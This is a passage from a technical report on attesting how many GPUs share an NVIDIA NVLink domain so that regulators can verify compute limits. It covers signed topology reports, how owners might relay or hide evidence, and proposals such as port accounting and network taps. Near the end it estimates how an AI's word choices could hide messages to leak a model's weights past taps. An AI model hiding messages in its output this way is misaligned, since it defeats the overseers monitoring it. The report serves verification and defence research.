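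NVIDIA has also created certificates for these trays. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists an authority named "VR NVL Switch Tray Identity" and four more beneath it. The names suggest that each tray will have its own identity in addition to its chips' identities, but NVIDIA does not document which component holds the tray's key or what that key signs.

These details could change soon. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2023, since updated) dates version 5.0 of the attestation guide to March 2026 and lists a version 6.0 without a date. Version 6.0 still includes both the new switch chip and the external roots of trust among the devices that support SPDM, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*.

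NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin's confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the operator of the machine, extends across the full rack. This seems to require evidence about the GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. In the summary of a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that one remaining challenge is to bind separate components together so that an attacker cannot relay evidence from one machine to another or substitute a different part.

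## How GPUs and switches are checked against each other

NVIDIA offers a tool that collects signed evidence from the GPUs and switches in one machine and checks whether they are connected as expected. It is probably the closest thing in use to domain attestation, meaning signed evidence of which GPUs share an NVLink domain. But the machine it checks is smaller and older than the NVL72. It has four NVSwitch chips and eight GPUs from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. NVIDIA also designed the tool for cloud customers, whose concerns differ from a regulator's.

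### Why a cloud customer would check the switches

A bank that rents GPUs may not want the cloud provider to see its data. With confidential computing, the bank's programs run in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this virtual machine's memory, so the provider's administrators can't read it even though they control the server.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and a GPU. A firewall in the GPU keeps the provider out of most of the GPU's memory.

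When a customer uses several GPUs, data also travels between them over NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the GPUs would normally have to encrypt this data too, because the links and switches lie outside the trusted part of the system. This encryption slows some workloads, so NVIDIA created a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Customers who use this mode have to trust the switches, so they have a reason to check them.

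### From pre-checks to the topology check

The customer runs the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the process in 16 steps, which come down to these:

1. The verifier counts the GPUs and switch chips.
2. It checks that each of them is set up for confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from every GPU and checks the reports.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switch chips.
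5. If the switch chips pass, it performs a topology check to make sure the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration."
6. It sets the GPUs to a "ready" state and shows the customer the results.

Gu and colleagues explain how the verifier checks one GPU's report. It first needs a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the GPU's driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then checks the report in the usual way.

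The GPU computes its signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key, which would not match the GPU's certificate.

The customer can check the reports on the same machine or have NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service check them. For confidential computing, NVIDIA has this service check the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU. Other companies' verifiers may also depend on it. When a customer asks Intel's Trust Authority to attest only a GPU, Intel sends the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies the answer into its own signed result, so Intel's signature adds no independent check of the GPU.

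Checking the reports locally reduces dependence on NVIDIA but doesn't end it, because the reference values and revocation status normally still come from NVIDIA. The newer version of the verifier, described in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, lets the user fetch both from other addresses. A government could perhaps run its own copies of these services if NVIDIA supplied the data.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run with the older version. The verifier finds eight GPUs and four switch chips, collects 12 reports and passes all five stages: the two sets of pre-checks, the two sets of reports and the topology check. The GPUs and the switch chips receive different nonces, so the nonces don't tie the two sets of reports together. The newer version can use one nonce for both. Either way, the verifier relies on the topology check to show that the 12 devices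 belong together, and the sample output reports only "success" for that check.

### Signed lists of neighbors

NVIDIA's description of the verifier doesn't specify what the topology check compares or what makes it fail. The contents of the reports suggest an answer. NVIDIA publishes lists of "claims," which are the facts that a verifier extracts from a report or establishes by checking it. Three optional claims concern connections:

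- the identifiers of the switch chips that a GPU connects to, in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*
- a switch chip's own identifier, in NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*
- the identifiers of the GPUs that a switch chip connects to, in the same document

In the server that Gu and colleagues used, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switch chips. The GPUs should therefore all list the same four switch chips, and the switch chips should all list the same eight GPUs. Each of the 32 connections should appear in two reports, one from the GPU and one from the switch chip.

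The topology check most likely compares these lists with each other, or with the number of devices the verifier counted at the start. If so, it should fail when a GPU lists a switch chip that has not supplied a report, or when the switch chips list eight GPUs but only seven have supplied reports.

The GPUs sign their lists of switch identifiers. Version 2.6.3 of NVIDIA's GPU verifier reads these identifiers from the "opaque" block of the GPU's reply, which holds the manufacturer's own data and comes with the measurements. According to Gu and colleagues, the signed report includes this block, so an operator couldn't change the list without invalidating the signature. The switch chips probably sign their lists too, since the verifier checks a signature on each switch report, but NVIDIA doesn't specify which part of the report contains the list.

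Comparing these lists can reveal a fraud that firmware measurements would miss. If an operator replaces one GPU's report with a report from a GPU in another server, the signature is still genuine and the firmware is still correct. But the substituted report contains a list of the four switch chips in that other server, so it doesn't match the other seven lists.

Similarly, if an operator withheld one GPU's report, all four switch chips would still list that GPU. This case is more useful to a regulator, because hiding a GPU would require keeping it off all four chips' lists as well as withholding its report.

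How hard that would be depends on details that NVIDIA doesn't document. The devices might compile their lists when they start or each time they produce a report. A GPU might or might not stay on the lists if it has no power or if the operator has disabled its links.

A verifier can match a GPU's list to particular switch chips, because each switch chip's report may include its own identifier. The documented GPU claims include no equivalent identifier, unless the general-purpose "Universal Entity Id" in every report serves this purpose. If it doesn't, a verifier could count the GPUs on a switch chip's list but couldn't tell which report belonged to which GPU.

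### Limits of the Hopper verifier

NVIDIA describes Protected PCIe as generally available, but the documented layout is always eight Hopper GPUs and four switch chips. Google Cloud describes the same layout for its own Protected PCIe evidence, which consists of a list of GPU reports and a list of switch reports. A regulator has little need for a signed count when the server's model already gives the maximum. The method is more valuable than the count, since NVIDIA documents no signed lists of neighbors for the GB200 NVL72.

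All 12 devices must also belong to a single confidential virtual machine, so one customer can collect every report. In a rack that several customers share, only the operator could easily do that. The verifier also doesn't have to handle partitions, because the whole domain has one user.

The customer runs the check for its own protection, which is a deeper difficulty. Gu and colleagues treat the confidential virtual machine as part of the trusted system and the cloud provider as the attacker, but a regulator may suspect the customer, or a company that both owns and uses the server. Such a company could alter its copy of the verifier to print "success" every time. It could also put the GPUs into the ready state without running the topology check, since that step is the user's choice.

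The signed reports don't have this weakness, because the signing keys stay inside the devices. The newer version of the verifier accepts reports saved in files, the nonce that the devices signed, and a policy written by the user, whereas the older version's policies were fixed. Someone outside the data center could therefore check the reports on another computer, which makes the newer version a natural starting point for one that serves an outside regulator.

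Another limit is that the NVLink traffic is unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. The reply adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary.

For a regulator who wants only a count, someone imitating a device is a more relevant danger than someone reading the traffic. If a GPU accepts whatever identifier arrives over the link, a false switch could send the identifier of a real one. NVIDIA doesn't document how the devices learn each other's identifiers, so this risk is hard to judge, though building a convincing false switch would be a major engineering project.

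NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That may be enough for a customer whose eight GPUs sit on one circuit board, but a regulator would need to repeat the check on an NVL72 because a technician can remove a tray after startup.

### What independent researchers could examine

NVIDIA publishes the verifier's code but not the firmware that produces the reports. Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the system from patents, talks, the open parts of the driver and their own experiments. The group published its findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) and a 2026 paper.

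An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents attribute the attestation report to different security processors in the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that the difference doesn't affect security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer, but a treaty inspector who wanted experts to read the code that signs the report would first have to find out which processor runs it.

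The researchers also tested how well the firewall hides an H100's control registers from the operator. Their program read about 4.2 million positions over PCIe. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't explain what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the exposed ones are harmless and asked for more transparency.

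In another experiment, the researchers found that the contents of commands passing between the driver and the GPU are encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata is not. An attacker who controls the server could use the metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They did not describe a way to forge an attestation report, which would matter most for counting GPUs.

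Their results don't extend to the topology check. Their server had eight H100s but didn't support the multi-GPU mode, so they tested one GPU at a time and didn't examine any switch reports.

### Blackwell's multi-GPU mode

Blackwell has a newer multi-GPU mode, which NVIDIA's code calls MPT and Google Cloud calls multi-GPU secure passthrough. Version 2.6.3 of NVIDIA's verifier added support for it. The opaque block of a GPU's report can now include a flag for one of three modes: single-GPU, MPT or Protected PCIe. If some GPUs are in single-GPU mode and others in MPT mode, the verifier rejects the whole set.

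Each GPU signs a flag that describes its configuration, and the verifier compares that flag across several GPUs. A regulator would want this kind of evidence about partitions, but the flag gives only the mode, not the number of GPUs that share it.

Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA expected to introduce NVLink encryption with Blackwell, and they outline how encrypted transfers between GPUs would have to work. Each pair of GPUs would agree on a key. The sender would encrypt the data and place it in a small unprotected area of memory, and the receiver would copy it from there and decrypt it. Eight GPUs would need 28 keys, and 72 GPUs would need 2,556.

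Better encryption may leave regulators with less evidence, because customers have much less need to trust switches that carry only encrypted data, or to collect attestation reports from them. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists only one switch chip in its prerequisites for switch attestation, the LS10, which supports Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA may have an equivalent for Blackwell servers, but those instructions don't mention one.

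Fabric Manager may also be moving out of the customer's reach. With Protected PCIe, NVIDIA lists it among the programs the customer must install before running the verifier. That seems to place it in the confidential virtual machine, whose starting state the CPU can attest. But a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, says the GPU generation determines whether Fabric Manager runs there or on the provider's side. If Blackwell moves it to the provider's side, as the reply seems to imply, evidence about the customer's virtual machine will no longer cover it.

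The attestation procedure that NVIDIA documents for confidential computing on Blackwell doesn't fit the GB200 NVL72. It combines a GPU report with measurements from an AMD or Intel CPU, but the GB200 rack has Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's newer attestation software also supports GPUs outside confidential computing, which may be a way around the problem. NVIDIA has not documented whether the reports would then list the switch chips.

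### Vera Rubin at rack scale

NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment," according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. This protected area for confidential work is supposed to cover the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink domain. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection, including all of NVLink. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds that the rack provides hardware-level attestation.

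Public descriptions of this protection are mostly marketing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, for example, promises nearly the same performance as without encryption, but readers can't tell from that what a rack's evidence contains. The table separates what NVIDIA documents from what it has announced.

| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
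| Status | Generally available | Supported in NVIDIA's verifier | Rack in production, format of rack-scale evidence not public |
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encryption expected, according to Gu and colleagues | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Signed GPU reports | Yes | Yes, with a flag for the mode | Announced |
| Signed switch reports | Yes | Not documented | Supported by the switch chip |
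| Lists of connected devices | Optional in GPU and switch reports | Not documented | Not documented |

NVIDIA's public documents therefore don't establish whether rack-scale evidence lists the members of the domain or whether it covers the switch trays. The summary of the June 2026 talk by Nertney and Gilson mentions attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as "a unified trusted system," which suggests that the evidence will include the switch chips. But the summary describes this as a challenge and doesn't mention the rest of the tray. Evidence about all 36 switch chips could still leave out the tray's operating system and Fabric Manager.

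The Vera Rubin switch chip could still report which GPUs are members, even though no entry in the published list of its measurements is described as recording GPUs. The Hopper verifier shows that a Hopper GPU's list of switch chips is in the opaque block, not among its 64 numbered measurements, and the switch chip could have a list of GPUs in the same place. An inspector with access to a rack could check by requesting a report, though NVIDIA might have to explain the format.

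Encryption might provide another way to list a domain's members. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, each GPU needs some record of the GPUs it shares keys with, and in principle it could sign that record. The record would probably cover only GPUs that are allowed to communicate. In a rack with two partitions of 36, each GPU would list 35 others, and no record would show all 72. A regulator whose rule applied to installed GPUs would still need evidence from the switches, which connect to both partitions.

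### Relay and substitution

Lists of neighbors only partly solve the problem of relay and substitution that Nertney and Gilson raise. They help against substituted GPUs and switch chips, as in the example of the GPU from another server, but not against substituted CPUs, because none of the documented GPU or switch claims identifies a CPU. A CPU report from one server could accompany GPU reports from another without contradicting the lists.

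They also fail against a complete relay. Suppose an owner has two identical eight-GPU servers, the first with approved software and the second without. A regulator asks the second server for evidence, and the owner forwards the request to the first. All 12 reports come back with valid signatures, the right nonces and matching lists. The topology check passes because the 12 devices are connected to each other, even though they are in the first server and the regulator asked about the second.

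A cloud customer is somewhat better protected than a regulator who only receives reports, because the customer's virtual machine negotiates encryption keys with the GPUs that do its work. As with switch trays, a record of the devices' identities from an earlier visit would expose the swap.

A rack's size adds to the work but is probably not the main obstacle. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips, so complete evidence would need reports from at least 144 devices. If the GPUs and switch chips listed each other, as they can on Hopper, a verifier would have to compare 2,592 connections, which is trivial for a computer.

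Deciding how many GPUs to expect is harder. An eight-GPU server should always have eight, so a verifier can treat any other number as a failure. An NVL72 may have only 68 while a compute tray is away for repair. Requiring all 72 would reject many racks with honest owners, but accepting any number could miss a tray whose GPUs the owner had kept off the lists.

Nertney and Gilson also mention gaps in the standards for attestation policy (the rules that determine which evidence is acceptable) and inconsistent implementations across the industry. Both problems would make it harder for a regulator to apply one test to racks from different suppliers.

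According to their summary, NVIDIA is extending attestation to "out-of-band" use, which normally means collecting evidence through a machine's management controller instead of through the customer's software. This could suit regulators better than the Hopper verifier does, because an owner could supply evidence about a whole rack without involving every customer. It is unclear from the summary whether these reports would include the lists of neighbors.

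## How an attestation of domain size could work

This design is an illustration, not a deployed system. It extends the idea behind the Hopper topology check, in which connected devices sign lists of each other, to a whole rack and to a verifier who doesn't trust the owner. Most of the parts exist in some form. GPUs and switch chips can already sign evidence about their firmware, and NVIDIA's control software maps every port. But NVIDIA does not document a signed version of that map for an NVL72.

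### The protocol

The verifier starts with the maker's root key, a list of acceptable firmware, and the number of ports on each model of GPU and switch chip. The owner declares which rack or racks form the domain.

1. Whenever an NVLink starts up, the devices at its two ends check each other. Each sends its certificate and a random number, and signs the number it receives. Each then stores the other's identifier and port number.
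2. The verifier sends one nonce for the whole domain, and the owner's software passes it to every GPU and switch chip.
3. Each GPU signs a report with the nonce, its own identifier, its firmware measurements and an entry for each of its 18 ports. The entry gives the state of the link and the switch chip and port at the other end.
4. Each switch chip signs a similar report with an entry for each of its 72 ports, naming the GPU connected there.
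5. The owner sends all the reports to the verifier, who checks the signatures, certificates, nonce and firmware.
6. The verifier accepts a link only if the reports from both ends name each other and agree on the port numbers.
7. The verifier then classifies every switch port as connected to a GPU, dark (with no working link) or trunk (for links to other switches).

The controller's wiring map already provides a format for most of this. According to NVIDIA's *Networking NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, the map also records each port's type and state.

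One port type is for internal management. NVIDIA uses these ports to connect switch trays in the same rack so that the subnet manager can configure the trays. The verifier would have to account for these ports separately and would need evidence from the chip's design that they cannot carry data between GPUs.

Step 1 has the least precedent, because NVIDIA doesn't document how devices learn each other's identifiers. On the GB200, the switch chip's signing key is in a separate security chip, so the list of ports would have to move from the switch chip to the security chip before it could be signed.

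The amount of data would not be a problem. A full NVL72 would produce 90 reports with a total of 2,592 entries, or about 41 kilobytes at 16 bytes per entry, plus signatures and certificates. Each switch tray has two 1-gigabit ports for managing NVLink and needs only one, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*.

### Accounting for every port

In a full NVL72, all 1,296 switch ports connect to GPUs, and each link appears in two reports. Removing one compute tray takes out four GPUs with 18 links each, which leaves every switch chip with 68 connected ports and four unconnected ones.

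| | Full NVL72 | NVL72 without one compute tray | Two-rack NVL36x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU reports | 72 | 68 | 72 |
| Switch reports | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Switch ports connected to GPUs | 1,296 | 1,224 | 1,296 |
| Dark switch ports | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Trunk ports | 0 | 0 | 1,296 |
| Total switch ports | 1,296 | 1,296 | 2,592 |

Each slot has fixed wiring, so a verifier with the wiring plan could work out that all 72 dark ports lead to the same slot. A single broken link would instead leave one dark port on a switch chip and one on a GPU.

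A port can be dark because the slot is empty, because the tray in it has no power, or because someone has turned off the link. The reports therefore show that 68 GPUs were connected, but not that only 68 were installed. If a switch chip in a one-rack domain has $c$ connected ports and $d$ dark ones, the number of installed GPUs $n$ satisfies

$$c \le n \le c + d$$

In an NVL72, $c + d$ is always 72, so signed reports alone can never prove that the rack has fewer than 72 GPUs installed. The upper bound would fall to 68 only if an inspector sealed the empty slot, or if the switch chips permanently disabled those ports and signed a statement that they had.

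Accepting only links that both ends report prevents an owner from exaggerating a domain's size. But an owner subject to a limit would want to understate its size. If a switch chip lists a GPU that has supplied no report, the link fails the test in step 6, although there is probably a GPU at the other end. A verifier enforcing a limit should count that GPU until the owner explains the discrepancy.

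### One rack and two racks

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* states that each GPU has one dedicated link to each of the 18 switch chips, as the bandwidth figures imply. Each switch chip's report would therefore list every connected GPU. To hide a GPU that was using NVLink normally, an owner would have to keep it off all 18 lists.

The extra lists also help with ordinary faults. When one link between a GPU and a switch fails, NVIDIA's software marks the GPU as having no NVLink, but the other 17 switch chips would presumably still detect it. The verifier would then count 72 GPUs, while Fabric Manager would count only 71 healthy ones.

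The 18 lists are not fully independent, because the switch chips normally run the same firmware and one flaw could affect them all. The lists protect much better against tampering with individual chips.

In the two-rack NVL36x2, each switch chip links directly to at most 36 GPUs. A verifier who received reports from only one rack would get a consistent account of 36 GPUs, 18 switch chips, 648 links to GPUs and 648 trunk ports. The domain could have 36 GPUs or 72, depending on where the trunk ports lead.

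Each switch chip would therefore have to sign the identity of the switch chip at the other end of each of its trunk links. The verifier would then request that chip's report, and continue until it had a report from every device named in any report. The two racks' 1,296 trunk ports form 648 links.

A dark trunk port is more worrying than a dark GPU port, because a whole rack could be at the other end. NVIDIA's software distinguishes GB200 switch trays that can connect to another rack from those that cannot by model code. If each tray signed its model code, a verifier could rule out trunk ports on a single-rack NVL72 without relying on the owner's declaration.

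### Five claims and how they could fail

A statement such as "this domain has 72 GPUs in two partitions" contains several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: each report comes from a different genuine device | Private keys stay inside the chips, and the maker certifies only real devices | A copied key or a false certificate |
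| Connection: NVLink joins the devices in the way the reports describe | Devices check each other over the link, and their firmware reports the result accurately | A firmware flaw, or equipment that relays the check to a device elsewhere |
| Completeness: no GPU in the domain is missing from the count | Every switch chip in the domain reports every port | A missing switch report, or a GPU without power |
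| Partitioning: only GPUs in the same partition can exchange data | The reports describe the routes in use, and no other path exists | Out-of-date information, or a path that bypasses the switches |
| Duration: the other claims stayed true between checks | Every relevant change leaves a trace | A change that someone reverses before the next check |

Identity is the most mature of these, but it depends on how well the chips resist physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues note that the scanning electron microscopes and focused ion beams used to examine and alter chips are becoming cheaper. Smaller features and more complex packaging make such attacks harder, but they also make tampering harder to detect. For a rule that limits domain size, the switch chips' keys matter most, because hiding a GPU would require false switch reports. Someone with a copied GPU key could report a GPU that doesn't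 exist or substitute one GPU for another.

Showing that no GPU has been left out depends on accounting for every switch port. If every port on every switch chip leads to a GPU that has supplied a report, no port is left for another GPU to join through. For a full NVL72, this would prove that the domain has exactly 72 GPUs, if the first two claims hold.

That proof covers only that domain, so it would not reveal a separate rack that the owner never declared. To find such racks, a regulator could use the certificates as well as sales records, because the maker could list every device it had certified. The verifier could cross off the devices that had supplied reports and ask about the rest, which might be spares, scrap or part of an undeclared rack.

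For partitioning, reports from the GPUs matter as much as reports from the switches, because NVIDIA's control plane isolates partitions partly by setting routes and memory addresses on the GPUs. A signed copy of those settings would be better evidence than the administrator's list of partitions, which can differ from the settings until someone resets the GPUs. The signed copy still wouldn't show data passing between partitions through memory on a shared Grace CPU, so the reports would also need to include whether extended GPU memory was on.

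### Changes between checks

An administrator can change a partition in seconds, so a correct report may not stay correct for long. Repeating the protocol at random times helps most with long violations. If the checks come on average every $m$ hours, a violation lasting $t$ hours escapes all of them with probability

$$P = e^{-t/m}$$

With one check a day on average, a 161-day training run on one rack would have essentially no chance of escaping detection, but someone who merged two partitions for an hour would escape 96 percent of the time. Even an average of one check an hour would miss 37 percent of these hour-long merges.

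The owner gets some warning when the nonce arrives. A one-minute deadline would leave too little time to remove and store several trays, but perhaps enough to restore the declared partitions. But NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running work, so an owner who did this at every check would lose a lot of computing time.

A better solution would be for every chip to keep a counter that increases whenever a link or partition changes and can never go down. Each chip would include its counter in its signed report. If two reports a month apart had the same counter values, no link or partition would have changed in between.

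The counters would rise often, since even a routine GPU reset briefly takes down the GPU's links. They would also have to keep their values through a loss of power. O'Gara and colleagues caution that designers built existing counters of this kind for different threats, so researchers would need to test them against an owner with physical access.

The affected chips would supply the missing detail by signing a new report after each change and sending it to the verifier. An owner could block these reports, so the chips would also have to send others at regular intervals and number every report. The verifier would then notice if one was missing, though an ordinary network failure might be the cause.

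The owner could keep the full history in an append-only log, where each entry includes a hash of the one before. If the owner sent the verifier the latest hash every day, the verifier could detect later changes to old entries. The entries themselves could stay in the data center until an inspector had a reason to read them. The devices would still have to sign the entries, because the log can't establish whether an entry was true when it was added.

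### Firmware limits and physical inspection

A limit fixed in firmware would reduce the need for frequent checks. The switch chips would not connect more than a set number of GPUs, and the verifier would only have to confirm that the chips were running that firmware. This would be most useful for limits below 72, since an NVL72 without trunk ports has no room for more GPUs anyway.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest having each chip encrypt everything it sends to other chips, so that whoever issued the keys could control how many chips were able to communicate. This would be more complicated if several companies' chips shared the domain. For chips without suitable encryption hardware, O'Gara and colleagues propose random identity checks instead, which would probably be less secure.

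A limit on the number of GPUs would avoid the problem that replacement parts pose for a fixed set. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone could securely update a fixed set's list of approved chips. In both versions, one firmware flaw could remove the limit from every rack of the same model.

Physical inspection covers some of what signed reports miss. An inspector can find trays that have no power, confirm that slots are empty and follow cables to neighboring racks, but cannot see partitions from outside or check every rack. Seals on slots and trays would show whether anyone had opened them since the last visit, as long as someone returns to check.

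For sites that inspectors rarely visit, O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that detect tampering and respond, for example by erasing keys. One type has a mesh of sensors, and another monitors how radio waves reflect inside the enclosure. Both types would have to let out a lot of heat. False alarms could also be a serious problem. A site with 1,000 NVL72 racks has 27,000 trays, so even one false alarm per tray every ten years would mean about seven a day.

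The right level of protection depends on how far the owner would go. Seals and occasional visits may deter a company that would be ruined by exposure. A government that didn't mind being caught could refuse to answer the nonce, and no attestation system can prevent that.

### Timing certificates

All the signed reports depend on the maker's keys. Alpay and Alpay (June 2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a method that works without those keys, for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether they are getting the one they paid for.

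The customer runs a program that measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to read from different regions of memory. The times depend on the chip's layout, so together they form a kind of fingerprint. The program condenses the measurements into a small certificate, which includes hashes of the results, the settings and the code. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU.

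Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs from three generations. They ran an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The times for each processing unit typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. In a comparison with an RTX PRO 6000, the method assigned all 358 processing units to the correct chip. But these are different products, and the study did not test whether the method can distinguish GPUs of the same model, such as the 72 in an NVL72.

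The method also revealed the internal layout of a B200, a two-die Blackwell GPU. The processing units split into two groups of 74, and reading from the other die's memory took 30 cycles longer, or 15.5 nanoseconds. These figures describe connections inside one GPU, and the study did not measure an NVLink domain.

Alpay and Alpay also checked location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes 0.79 milliseconds round trip must come from within 79 kilometers. Using 168 measuring points around the world, they placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Results were much less precise with fewer measuring points. With 30, they could not rule out Reykjavik for a GPU supposedly in Sofia.

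Timing the reply could help against an owner who forwards the nonce to a compliant rack elsewhere, because the owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The chips would have to sign quickly, since each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

The fingerprint itself is less useful to a regulator. In the study, the customer runs the program and the provider is the suspect. An owner under suspicion could run the program and make up the measurements, because the GPU does not sign the certificate.

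Someone could adapt the approach to measure data transfers between GPUs. NVLink has several times the bandwidth of the scale-out network, so a fast enough transfer among 72 GPUs would be good evidence that they share a domain. But the test would show only a minimum size, since the owner could leave other GPUs in the domain out of it.

### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world to stop the owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

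A device on each outside link would hash the contents of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. It would also rewrite parts of the packet headers and send packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the headers nor the timing could carry hidden messages. Later, the verifier could choose some of the hashes and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and compare the results.

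Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without computing anything, would give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. If the device needed random numbers, both sides would help generate them.

The researchers estimate the storage cost for a data center with 100,000 Hopper GPUs that produces 200 million tokens per second. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, about 40 GB/s would leave the building. The owner would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with 96 percent probability.

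The largest remaining gap is in the AI's own output, where small variations in word choice could carry a hidden message. At 0.1 bits per token, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. More predictable computation could narrow this gap. These figures are calculations, and the researchers say the design still needs a practical test.

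Like the timing study, this one did not measure an NVLink domain. The taps would be on the data center's outside links, so they would miss traffic within a rack or between racks in the same building. The researchers leave taps inside the data center to later work. Taps on the scale-out network could be especially useful to a regulator, because it can infer much more about training from domain size when it also knows the bandwidth between domains.

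Tapping NVLink itself would be far harder. The links inside an NVL72 are copper, so optical splitters would not work on them. The rack's 72 GPUs can also send each other a total of about 65 TB/s, roughly 1,600 times the outside traffic that the researchers assumed for the entire data center.

### What operators would have to disclose

Besides the number of GPUs, a full set of port reports would show each GPU's permanent identifier, any broken links and the size of every partition, which might reveal how much computing power each customer was renting. A series of reports would show when the owner expanded, made repairs or moved customers. Operators don't necessarily share such details even with their customers. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, for example, lets customers use GPUs without knowing how NVLink connects them.

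O'Gara and colleagues warn that fear of leaks could make developers race harder, and that governments would be particularly reluctant to expose military systems. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to give its agencies access to encrypted calls. Objections to the surveillance and weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from being widely adopted.

Many rules would need only a threshold claim, such as "no partition in this domain has more than 36 GPUs." The owner could give the signed reports to an agreed program running under confidential computing. The program would check them and sign a yes-or-no answer, so the verifier would never receive the map. The verifier would have to trust the maker of the processor that ran the program.

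A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could avoid that extra trust. The owner would prove that it had a complete set of correctly signed reports and that every partition in them was within the limit. Someone would first have to translate all the rules of the port account into mathematical form, and the proof would take much more computing than checking 90 signatures. It would still depend on the devices that signed the reports to report accurately.

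A simpler method is to disclose a random sample. The owner would send a hash of each rack's map, and the verifier would then choose which maps to open. If 50 of 1,000 racks had false maps, opening 60 would give at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, and the other 940 would stay private.

A verifier can guess a short message by hashing every possibility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover any three-token output from its hash within a month. Recovering a GPU count between 0 and 72 would be almost instant. The owner would therefore have to add a long random number to each map before hashing it, and reveal that number only when opening the map.

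The GPUs' permanent identifiers could also stay private. The agreed program could replace each one with a temporary code that stayed the same across all racks during one check, so that a tray moved between racks was not counted twice. Changing the codes for the next check would stop the verifier from tracking individual GPUs over time. But it would also stop the verifier from confirming that the same GPUs had stayed in the domain, which would weaken the evidence for duration.

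Threshold claims can still leak information if the verifier asks about several limits. An owner who answered yes to a limit of 40 GPUs and no to 35 would reveal that the largest partition has between 36 and 40. The rule should therefore fix the threshold in advance. It should also specify what happens after a failed check, because a "no" doesn't distinguish a violation from a broken switch chip, and the owner would have to reveal at least part of the map to explain it.

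## What third-party chips on NVLink would change

The design for attesting a domain depends on NVIDIA at every step. NVIDIA certifies the GPUs and switch chips, publishes the reference values and writes the control software. Attestation gets more complicated when other companies' chips join NVLink, which NVIDIA began to allow in May 2025 through its NVLink Fusion program. The adopter with the firmest schedule expects its first systems in the second half of 2027, so regulators still have some time to decide what attestation to require for such chips.

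### What NVIDIA sells and what it keeps

NVIDIA (2025) announced NVLink Fusion as a way for other companies to combine their own CPUs and AI accelerators (XPUs) with NVIDIA's racks, networks and software.

A third-party CPU connects to the GPUs beside it through NVLink-C2C, the short chip-to-chip link between NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs and GPUs. The CPU's designer licenses the link and builds it into the chip. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*, NVIDIA had offered this license since 2022, but by May 2025 no other company had publicly released a chip that used the link.

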